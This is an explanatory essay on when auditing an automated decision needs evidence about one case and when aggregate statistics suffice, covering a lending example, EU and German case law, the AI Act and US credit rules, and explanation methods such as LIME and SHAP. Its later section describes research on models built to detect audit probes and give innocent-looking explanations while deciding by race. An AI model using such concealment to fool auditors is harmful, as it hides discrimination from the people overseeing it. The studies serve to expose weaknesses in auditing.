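# When auditing one AI decision needs evidence about that case, and when statistics are enough

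## Two kinds of evidence about an automated decision

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use software to decide, or help staff decide, things like who gets a loan, which job applications a recruiter reads and which X-rays a doctor looks at again. Newer AI systems also carry out whole tasks for their users, such as writing and running code. Regulators, courts, auditors and the organisations that run these systems have reasons to check them. They can examine what went into one decision, or they can compile statistics on thousands of decisions.

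A model is a computer program that turns inputs into an output, usually using patterns it has learned from past examples. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a feature as an input variable, such as an applicant's income. A score is the number the model outputs, such as an estimated 0.82 chance that the applicant will repay a loan. A threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into a yes or a no, and it is set by people rather than learned by the model. In Google's example, a patient with a score of 0.95 tests positive for a disease when the threshold is 0.94, but negative a year later, when the threshold has been raised to 0.97. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take actions over many steps. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model (a model that produces text) writes out before it answers or acts.

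Instance-level evidence concerns one decision or action, including its inputs, the record of it, the reasons for it, and what would have changed it. Population-level evidence consists of statistics over many decisions, such as error rates, differences between groups, or trial results. The distinction doesn't depend on the amount of data. A single percentage is population-level evidence if it summarizes many decisions, and a log of what one agent did in an afternoon is instance-level evidence even if it runs to thousands of lines.

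### One lender and 10,000 applications

Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 applications it decides in a year, and 200 of the people it refuses would have repaid. For an auditor who knows nothing else about them, each refused applicant has a 10% chance (200 out of 2,000) of being someone who would have repaid.

The lender can use this figure to compare the model with a rival, or to ask whether its threshold is too strict. But the figure doesn't show which refused applicants would have repaid, and dividing them into smaller groups doesn't change that. Suppose 400 of the refused applicants scored just under the threshold, and 100 of those would have repaid. The chance of repayment is then 25% for someone in that group and about 6% for the other 1,600. The auditor now has a better estimate for each applicant but still cannot tell which 100 of the 400 would have repaid.

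One refused applicant scored 0.64, below the approval threshold of 0.70. Her file lists an unpaid debt that belongs to a stranger with a similar name. The auditor deletes the entry, reruns the same version of the model and gets 0.75, enough for approval. For this test, the auditor needs a decision record, meaning the stored inputs, model version, outputs and steps from which one decision can be reconstructed. The finding about this applicant would be the same if the 10% figure were 1% or 30%.

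The auditor has found that the lender refused her on a false fact and that its own rule would have approved her on the true ones. This doesn't establish whether she would have repaid, because 0.75 is itself a forecast that the model bases on other people. "Wrongly refused" can therefore mean that the borrower would have repaid or that the lender got its own decision wrong, and the wrong debt entry proves only the second. Her file also reveals little about the other 1,999, since the mix-up may be a one-off or an error that the lender's data supplier makes every day.

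Errors of this sort are common enough to worry about. In a 2013 study by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), 1,001 consumers reviewed 2,968 of their own credit reports with a trained helper. One in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after a dispute, and one in twenty had errors serious enough that they might pay more for a loan or insurance. In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup Improving the Accuracy of Credit Reports* (2024), 44% of the people who had managed to check their reports found at least one error, and 27% found one about debts. The FTC's figures are more reliable because they come from completed disputes, while the Consumer Reports figures rest on what consumers reported. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) still treats the FTC study as the landmark, and lists "mixed files", which contain another person's information, among the typical errors.

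Most errors in a file would not change most decisions, though. In the FTC study, corrections moved a score by more than 25 points for only about one consumer in twenty, and by more than 100 for one in 250. So after finding the stranger's debt, the auditor in the example still has to run the model again to see whether the decision changes.

The population figure has its own weakness, because nobody ever observes the 200. A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) treats this as a missing-data problem in which the lender's own decisions determine which outcomes are missing. According to *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), analysts often drop the refused applicants and measure performance on the approved ones, who are a different set of people. The same paper estimates the missing outcomes partly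 from how refused applicants behaved on other loans and cards. This is sensible, but it assumes that someone who pays a credit card on time would have paid this loan as well. In practice, then, the 10% would be an estimate with a margin of error. The finding about the stranger's debt doesn't have this uncertainty, because it doesn't depend on what anyone would have repaid.

### An older problem in courts and statistics

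Lawyers faced the same difficulty long before AI. A toxicologist can testify that benzene causes leukaemia, but the jury has to decide whether it caused this plaintiff's leukaemia. As Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014) write in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, "scientists generalize while courts particularize." They call general testimony "framework evidence" and testimony that applies it to the case at hand "diagnostic evidence", and they want courts to admit the two under different standards. They object that judges sometimes let an expert move from one to the other and sometimes don't, and rarely explain which they have chosen or why.

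Statisticians make a similar distinction between the effects of causes and the causes of effects. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) illustrates it with a headache. Trials on many people can help Ann decide whether to take an aspirin. But once she has taken one and her headache has gone away, the trials give only indirect evidence about whether the aspirin cured it, because nobody saw how her head would have felt without the pill.

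Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and that it did so in their own cases. Pfizer won. The court found the general link unproven at the three lower doses and open to argument only at the highest, and it held that the women in the two test cases could not establish the individual link. Dawid and Musio use one such patient, whom they call Juanita, to distinguish four kinds of question. Forecasting is about whether she is likely to develop diabetes on the drug, backcasting is about whether a woman who has diabetes took it, and decision is about whether Juanita should take it. Good data on people like her can answer these three, at least in principle. Attribution is about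 whether the drug caused the diabetes she has. We already know that she took the drug and fell ill, so only the causal link is uncertain, and group data can usually only put upper and lower limits on its probability.

An auditor can rerun a model without the debt entry in a few seconds, but nobody can rerun three years of Juanita's life without Lipitor. Stewart (2026) makes this point in *Beyond Explanation* about scores and thresholds, which allow exact "what if" tests where human judgments rarely do. However, rerunning the model only shows what affected its output. If the complaint is about a later injury or loss, the output is just one of the steps that led to it, and the other steps can be as hard to rerun as Juanita's three years.

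### Explanation and its alternatives

In AI policy, the question of when to examine a single decision goes back at least to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. At the time, scholars were arguing over whether new European data-protection law contained a right to an explanation. The paper defines an explanation as an account, in terms a person can follow, of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. Computer scientists call such an account of one output a local explanation, and software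 can produce it by varying the inputs and recording how the result changes.

Explanations take time and money, so the group did not want to require one for every decision, such as a smart toaster's decision that the bread is ready. They found that society tends to demand an explanation when the decision affects someone other than the decider, when knowing about a mistake would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one.

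They then compare explanation with two other tools. One is the theoretical guarantee, a proof that a system has some property. People trust encryption on this basis, without needing an explanation. But a proof requires a problem that can be stated completely in formal terms, which is rare in lending or medicine.

The other tool is empirical evidence, by which Doshi-Velez and colleagues mean measures of a system's overall performance. If an automatic landing system has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, or a diagnostic aid lowers mortality, that result can justify using the system without an explanation of any single landing or diagnosis. Statistics can also show that a loan system favours men over women when other factors are equal, and the group noted that some subtle errors and some discrimination show up only in aggregate. In their view, however, statistics cannot settle blame or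 innocence for a particular decision.

They therefore recommend statistics when people can say in advance what counts as a bad outcome and can wait until some bad outcomes have happened. They recommend explanation when the goals are unclear or the inputs may be wrong, as with the stranger's debt. Measuring an error rate requires errors to happen, and if a failure is rare and very harmful, an overseer may not want to wait for enough of them.

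The comparison holds up well, but it treats explanation as the only way to study a single case. In the lender example, checking the file against the facts exposed the mistake, while an accurate explanation of the decision ("refused because of an unpaid debt") would have repeated the falsehood. The group was also confident that software avoids the biases that make people's accounts of their own decisions unreliable, because it can store its inputs and steps exactly. Whether explanations of models deserve that confidence has since become a research question. Calling the two kinds of evidence "alternatives" also understates how they can work together. The paper reports that in US disputes over jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender can be enough to oblige the decision-maker to explain itself. Its most practical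 recommendation was that designers store the data from each decision, because a doctor who is sued can often reconstruct her reasons, but an investigator can't reconstruct a system's decision once its inputs have been deleted.

One experiment gives some support to the idea that different kinds of evidence expose different faults. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to judge how fair a model was when it predicted whether defendants would reoffend. For 23 defendants in the data, all very close to the threshold, changing only the recorded race changed the prediction. Some participants saw a local explanation, such as a statement that a defendant of another race would have got a different prediction. Others saw a description of the whole model, or figures on how many people in each group had reoffended. Participants rated the race-dependent predictions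 as less fair than the others, and the gap was wider among those who saw local explanations. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. The overall difference between explanation styles narrowly missed statistical significance, and the "another race" statement lowered ratings only among the roughly two-thirds of participants who already thought it unfair to use race.

US rules for lenders have long called for both kinds of evidence. According to *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender that refuses credit to state its specific reasons, not just its general policies. Federal Reserve guidance asked banks to test and monitor whether a model as a whole is accurate and robust. A bank could do well on one and badly on the other. Some newer tools try to connect the two levels. *Counterfactual,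 Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents one that starts from a gap between groups and identifies the individual decisions behind it, ranked for a compliance team to review.

### What an overseer may want to know

"Is this system acceptable?" is too vague to tell anyone which evidence to collect. Overseers mostly have something narrower in mind:

- Should anyone use the system at all?
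- Does it treat groups differently?
- Did this decision follow the stated rule?
- Was this decision right?
- What caused this harm, and will it recur?
- Should this action go ahead?

Some of these are less alike than they look. A decision can follow the stated rule exactly and still be wrong, as the refusal over the stranger's debt was. Stewart separates "why this decision?" from "was it correct?" and argues that work on accountability has mostly addressed the first, leaving people able to understand a refusal but with no means to challenge it. A system can also be worth using because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces, even if its mistakes fall mainly on one group.

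The family of someone killed in a self-driving car crash wants to know what happened in that crash. The regulator wants to know that too, and also whether other cars running the same software will crash in the same way.

The question of whether an action should go ahead arises mostly with agents. An agent proposes to delete a database or send a payment, and a person or another program has to allow or stop it. There is no outcome to investigate yet. The overseer can examine the proposed action, the steps that led to it, and perhaps a chain of thought, but often has very little time.

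## A refused phone contract and the European right to an explanation

The person an automated decision went against has the clearest interest in that decision. If she lives in the European Union, her main legal tool is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let her bring in a human, state her view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives her access to the data the organisation holds about her and, when a decision falls under Article 22, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

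For several years nobody could say with confidence how much information that was. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave the fullest answer so far in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

### What the company told CK

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer whom the court papers call CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough for the monthly payment. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind the assessment.

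The company went to court instead. It argued that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told CK, which included a score and the statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that CK could not understand from this how the company had forecast her behaviour. The ruling became final. The company added no information, yet the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation. CK challenged that decision too, and the Administrative Court in Vienna had to decide exactly what information the company owed her.

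It appointed an expert, who said CK should get the personal data behind each factor in the score (her date of birth, address and sex, for example), the value she received on each factor, the ranges within which different data earn the same value, and the mathematical formula. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before hers and the six months after. These other people's results would let CK test the company's explanation of her own score. With only her own figures, she would have to trust that the company had used this formula.

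The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. The information CK had received described her credit standing as very good, but the profile behind the refusal implied that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. It looked as though the operator had acted on a different assessment from the one the company had described.

### Whether the right existed at all

Scholars had argued about whether the GDPR grants a right to explanation since before it took effect. Goodman and Flaxman, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2017), expected the law to let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the binding articles promise only an account of how a system works in general, not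 of why it reached a specific decision. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which isn't binding by itself. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), thought this reading too narrow. In their view, information is "meaningful" only if it helps the person use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision, and a general description of the system often doesn't.

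### What the Court required

The CJEU reasoned much as Selbst and Powles had. It compared the language versions of the GDPR, which variously render "meaningful" as useful, relevant or important, and treated these senses as complementary. It then reasoned from the purpose of the right that someone can't effectively challenge a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so Article 15 must give her what she needs to challenge it. The Court concluded that she has "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for her.

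The company has to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used, and the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them. Because the explanation must cover what was actually applied, an accurate account of equal weighting would be no use to her if the assessment that led to the refusal of her contract had worked differently. The Court held that if the company had withheld the profile it made for the phone operator, CK could demand it, and the company would also have to explain why that profile's result differed from the one it had told her about.

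The company must explain the calculation in a way CK can follow, even if its system is complicated. Handing over the algorithm doesn't satisfy this duty, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The Court considered neither concise and intelligible enough for the person receiving it.

This is a sensible standard for CK but a poor one for an auditor, who can't rerun a decision from a plain-language summary. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a data protection authority can obtain all the information it needs for its work, so it can ask for the formula even where the applicant gets only an explanation of it.

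The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, meaning a statement of a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In an invented example, the company might tell her that she would have passed with two more years at her current address. Such an explanation is short, concerns her and reveals little of the formula. But if the company chooses which changes to mention, it can leave others out. The Court offered the idea to the Vienna court only as a possibility, and didn't examine whether such statements are accurate or whether they help people get refusals reversed.

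CK's right to check that her data are correct comes from a different part of Article 15, which gives her access to the data. That right is the more useful of the two for the applicant in the earlier example, who has a stranger's debt on her file.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

As a rule, Austrian law denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes some of the information deserves protection must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

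The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. CK therefore has no automatic claim to the list, but a judge can look at it for her. This is a reasonable compromise, though it relies on judges being able to assess a scoring model, and the Vienna court had needed an expert to decide what to ask for. The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so it never ruled on whether the operator should have given CK the contract. A proper explanation might have shown that the company had applied its own rule correctly.

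### When a score counts as a decision

Credit bureaus used to have a simpler defence, that they don't decide anything. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, describes how this worked in Germany. When a bank refused someone, it referred them to SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a probability and the bank had made the decision.

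The CJEU dealt with this in an earlier case, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), in December 2023. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), the court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the score is decisive for a third party's action, such as granting a loan. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the bureau, which knows how it calculated the score, and not only on a bank that may have seen only the score.

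However, the ruling meant that a refused applicant had to prove the score had been decisive in her case before she could get an explanation of it. She could hardly do so, because the evidence was inside the bank.

### The SCHUFA judgments of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem in four judgments on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that their legal reasoning is almost identical and that only the facts differ, such as each claimant's scores and the banks that had requested them.

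SCHUFA forms its scores by matching a person's data against groups of people who had similar data in the past. It sorts the data into types, such as past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, current use of credit and length of credit history. In 2023 it sent each claimant a letter with a table of the scores it had passed to businesses over the previous twelve months, including a risk rating for each type of data. Schebitz (2026) explains in *SCHUFA-Auskunft* that the claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had produced these numbers.

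The table of ratings in those letters doesn't show how much each rating counts toward the score. Suppose SCHUFA rates someone's recent credit activity as high-risk, because she applied for three credit cards in a month, and rates everything else as low-risk. The card applications explain her poor score if recent activity counts for a lot, but if it counts for very little, something else must explain it.

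According to Rijo, the court held that if a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It can't refuse by stating in general terms that its method is a business secret. Hesse (2026) notes in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that if the claimants have this right, the 2023 letters didn't satisfy it.

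SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals. As Hubrig reads the earlier ruling, the Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of its criteria almost without exception. The Federal Court of Justice allows the deeper explanation only where a score has had an adverse consequence, so it sent the cases back to Dresden to check each score for one. It also found two parts of the claimants' requests too vague, and the claimants must rewrite those parts.

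The judges also had doubts about the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers. No bank receives it, so it's hard to see how it could have decided anything. It can also differ from the scores that businesses receive. In an example from Blasek's (2025) slides, someone with a base score of 99.62% has a score of 9955 for banks and 9988 for online and mail-order shops. A consumer who asks how SCHUFA calculated her base score may therefore be asking about the wrong number, much as CK seems to have received an explanation of the wrong assessment.

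The court made it easier for claimants to prove their case. Hesse explains that a consumer now only has to show that a business received her score and decided against her at around the same time. The courts will then presume that the score was decisive. Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule" and says it reverses the burden of proof. According to Rijo, six higher regional courts had been asking consumers for too much proof.

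Timing is weak evidence about a single case. A bank that looks up every applicant's score will have received one shortly before every refusal, including those it based on a low income or a missing document. The better argument for the presumption is that the bank knows what it did with a score, while outsiders can hardly ever find out. If the score didn't matter, SCHUFA and the bank can show this far more easily than the applicant can show the opposite.

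Hubrig mainly objects that people can now use the right only when it is too late, because someone who wants to know how SCHUFA calculates her score has to wait until she has lost a loan or a flat. This is a reasonable objection, since an applicant would rather find a problem before she applies. But it applies only to how SCHUFA weights her data. Anyone can ask to see her data without having been refused anything, and that is enough to find a stranger's debt in her file.

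### A new German rule on scoring

Part of this complaint may already be out of date. A new section on scoring, § 37a, came into force in Germany's Federal Data Protection Act on 20 November 2026, a month after the judgments. The text is in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), which implements the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive.

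Anyone who produces scores of this kind must now tell the person, if she asks:

- which of her data and which criteria went into the score
- how the categories of criteria, and the individual criteria with the most influence, weigh against each other
- how informative her particular score is
- what scores the company has produced and who received them

The wording does not make this depend on a refusal. Courts have not yet interpreted it, but on a plain reading she can get the most important weights before she applies for anything. The company must keep the necessary information for a year, which creates at least part of a decision record. Someone who first learns of a problem after eighteen months may find the record gone.

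The third item on the list is unusual because the information needed to explain it isn't in her own file. A score of 97% means something only if about 97 in 100 people with that score have paid, or at least if the company knows how many did. To explain how informative the score is, a company would probably have to give her some population-level evidence. The section also allows a company to use data only if a scientifically recognised statistical method shows that they matter for the forecast, which no single case can establish.

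In exchange, § 37a exempts scoring from the general restriction in Article 22, on certain conditions. For example, the company may not use a person's age, sex, name or address data, or data from social networks. The Vienna expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the factors behind CK's score, and a German company could no longer use any of them for this purpose. A person who suspects that one of them counted against her therefore does not need to argue about its weight, since any use of it would break the rule. She can also still contest a decision based on the score and ask for a human to make it.

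### Rules for lenders and users of AI

Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers rights against the lender when a credit check involves automated processing of personal data. The consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including "the logic and risks involved" and the effect on the decision. She can also state her view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The word "involves" makes these rights broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, because they still apply when a clerk signs off on the result.

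According to the Austrian Parliament, member states had to pass national rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. The German research institute iff (2026) says the directive now covers loans under €200 and thinks it could lead to more careful lending. The directive probably wouldn't have helped CK, though, because an ordinary phone subscription paid monthly generally isn't credit.

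Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies beyond lending. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the "high-risk" systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include tools for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

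Like the Consumer Credit Directive, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part. But the organisation that used the system must give the explanation, and in a case like CK's that could be a phone operator that has only the score. The operator and the credit bureau might then each refer the applicant to the other, as banks and bureaus used to. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so for a fully automated refusal the GDPR would often apply instead.

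Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the core rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for those in Annex III. The proposal would postpone the rule that classifies a system as high-risk but leave the date for Article 86 unchanged. A company could then argue that there are no high-risk systems yet for Article 86 to cover.

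US lenders have had a narrower duty for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must either send the principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that using a model too complex for them to explain doesn't excuse them from this duty, which is also the CJEU's position. But the reasons can be very brief. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a notice to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short, and the lender doesn't have to explain how much the factor counted.

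A second US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to name the bureau and disclose any credit score it used. The lender therefore tells a US applicant what the SCHUFA claimants could establish only with a legal presumption.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself requires lenders to give reasons, so the CFPB can't abolish that duty by rewriting Regulation B. Statistical checks on lenders have less protection. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B. This liability covers practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. The proposal wouldn't change the notices, so each refused applicant would still get reasons, but those can't reveal discrimination that shows up only across many decisions.

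The rules differ in how much they reveal about the applicant and how much about the system that assessed her:

| Rule | Facts about the person | Facts about the system |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Which of her data the company used, and the result | The procedure and principles it applied |
| German § 37a | Her data, her scores and who received them | The criteria and the most important weights |
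| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Her assessment and its effect on the decision | The logic and risks of the processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of the decision | The role of the AI system in the procedure |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The principal reasons for the refusal | None |

### Uber's drivers

A complaint about one decision sometimes uncovers a fault that has little to do with the person complaining. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the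 accounts permanently. Drivers lost their Uber income while they were locked out.

The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Dutch authority handled because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had broken the GDPR's restriction on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has since stopped the practice, according to the EDPB, but it has appealed and no court has given a final judgment.

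To reach this finding, the authority had to establish how Uber's process worked, and whether a person looked at a case before the software locked the driver out. It didn't need to know whether any of the 171 drivers had committed fraud, or how often the software was wrong. Even if the software had been right about 99% of the drivers it suspended, Uber would still have needed a lawful basis and the required safeguards for letting it decide alone. The complaints could show that something had gone wrong for particular drivers, but the authority punished a fault in a procedure that applied to all of them.

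The fine establishes only that a human should have looked at the case. To clear himself of a fraud allegation, an individual driver also needs to know which trips the software flagged as suspicious and what actually happened on them.

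## Whether local explanations are true of the model

The CJEU held that CK must get an explanation of the procedure the company actually applied to her data. If a company's model is too complicated for its staff to read, they usually run a separate program that explains the score after the model has produced it. Researchers have tested such programs for years and found that they can produce convincing but false explanations of the model, sometimes because someone has tampered with the model but often without any bad intent.

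These tests check only whether an explanation fits the model. They don't show whether a true explanation is grounds for reversing a decision, and they mostly leave out explanations that language models write about themselves.

### Four ways to explain one refusal

The applicant with a stranger's debt on her file scored 0.64, below the threshold of 0.70. Four common methods could explain why she was refused. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, produce a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output.

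LIME makes many altered copies of her file by adding random noise to each figure, such as her income or the size of the debt. It runs every copy through the model and records the scores. Then it fits a simple formula in which each feature raises or lowers the score in proportion to its size, giving the most weight to the copies closest to her real file. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) gives the weight of a copy as exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real file and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The explanation is the set of numbers in the fitted formula. LIME might report, for example, that each extra €1,000 of debt lowers her score by 0.05.

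SHAP compares her with the average applicant. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a simplified model that uses only two facts and gives these scores:

| | No debt on file | Debt on file |
|---|---|---|
| Income above the median | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Income below the median | 0.65 | 0.44 |

One applicant in ten has a debt on file, equally often in both income groups. The average score is then 0.68. Our applicant has an above-median income and a debt, so she scores 0.64, which is 0.04 below average. SHAP divides this difference between the two features by filling in her facts one at a time:

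- Debt first: the average score of people with a debt is 0.54, so the debt counts for −0.14. Adding her income brings the score up to 0.64, so income counts for +0.10.
- Income first: the average score of people with above-median incomes is 0.74, so income counts for +0.06. Adding her debt brings the score down to 0.64, so the debt counts for −0.10.

SHAP averages over both orders, which gives −0.12 for the debt and +0.08 for income. These add up to −0.04, as they should. With d features, SHAP makes such a comparison for every set of the other features, and a set of size k gets the weight k!(d − k − 1)!/d!. For 20 features that means 524,288 comparisons per feature, so in practice the software uses a sample.

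Deleting the debt would raise her score by 0.11, from 0.64 to 0.75. The −0.12 measures something different. The two numbers happen to be close in size here, but they can be far apart in other models.

Anchors looks for a rule under which the decision mostly stays the same. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule's precision as the share of cases satisfying it that get the same decision, and its coverage as the share of all cases that satisfy it. In the simplified model, "has a debt on file" is a perfect anchor for her refusal, with a precision of 100%, because everyone with a debt scores below 0.70. Its coverage is 10%.

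A counterfactual explanation ideally gives the smallest change that would have led to approval, which for her is removing the debt. For a realistic model, the software has to search for that change, and it usually returns a nearby file that the model approves, but a smaller change might have been enough.

### A model that used only race

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) set out to build a model that blatantly discriminates but still gets innocent-looking explanations. Using records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, they started with a model that labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk.

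Slack and colleagues exploited the altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to a model. Random changes to a file often produce combinations that no real person has, so a second program can learn to distinguish the copies from real files. They trained such a program and put it in front of the model. The model decided by race when the program classified a file as a real defendant's, and by an invented feature unrelated to race when the program classified it as an altered copy. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly measured how the model treated altered copies rather than real defendants.

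On defendants the researchers set aside for testing, LIME ranked the invented feature first in every case. In one example, LIME's number for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the invented feature got 0.42. The attack worked less often on SHAP, but race still was no longer ranked first in 84% of cases. The researchers got similar results with a model that judged 1,000 German loan applicants by gender alone, where the attack worked in 91% of cases for LIME and 85% for SHAP.

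The attack has limits. A model built to deceive LIME didn't deceive SHAP, so the company has to guess which tool the auditor will use. The version built against SHAP matched the original race-based decisions for only 91% of real defendants. An auditor who looked at many decisions together would also easily expose the model by counting its predictions by race. However, *The Unseen Hand* (2026) reports a newer attack that can get past both SHAP and group statistics. It brings the SHAP value of a protected feature to effectively zero and pushes standard measures of group fairness close to their ideal values.

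Chauhan and colleagues repeated the Florida experiment with nearly identical results, then tried to fix the problem by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combination still identified race when the detection program was accurate enough to defeat SHAP alone, and its performance declined more gradually than LIME's. But they tested it only against attacks aimed at LIME or SHAP separately. A company that knew about the fix would presumably design an attack against the combination.

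Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) report in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that an explanation can be changed without changing the model. They trained a model on US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. When they used SHAP to explain the prediction for one person, age was the most important feature. They then grouped ages into 12 ranges for the explanation only, and age dropped to fifth place, though the explanation still agreed with the prediction. SHAP measures importance by comparison with what is usual in the data, and an exact age can be unusual while the range around it is common. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race almost to zero.

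This worries me less as a form of fraud than as an ordinary accident, since analysts group ages into ranges all the time.

A lender could pick the grouping that makes age look harmless, or it could arrive at the same explanation without noticing that other groupings were possible.

### Six methods, one case

An explanation also depends on the method used to produce it. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

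The researchers then ran six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on the same predictions from several models. They compared which features each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether it showed each feature raising or lowering the output. For a neural network that used seven facts about each defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse for credit data with 20 features, and worse again for news articles, where every word is a feature. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, but some other pairs had almost nothing in common.

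The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong about the model. LIME estimates how the score changes around her file, while SHAP divides up the difference between her score and the average. But a refusal letter would present either result as "the main reasons". When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of their answers about how to resolve the conflict they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know.

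*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. A lender would then less often have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and still leave out the same thing.

### What an attribution can't reveal

Suppose a model uses only income, and one person's score is exactly the average. SHAP divides the difference between a score and the average among the model's inputs. Here there is no difference, so SHAP gives her income a value of zero. But a slightly higher income might raise her score steeply, lower it or leave it unchanged. The zero is correct by SHAP's definition, but it can't be used to tell whether earning more would help her.

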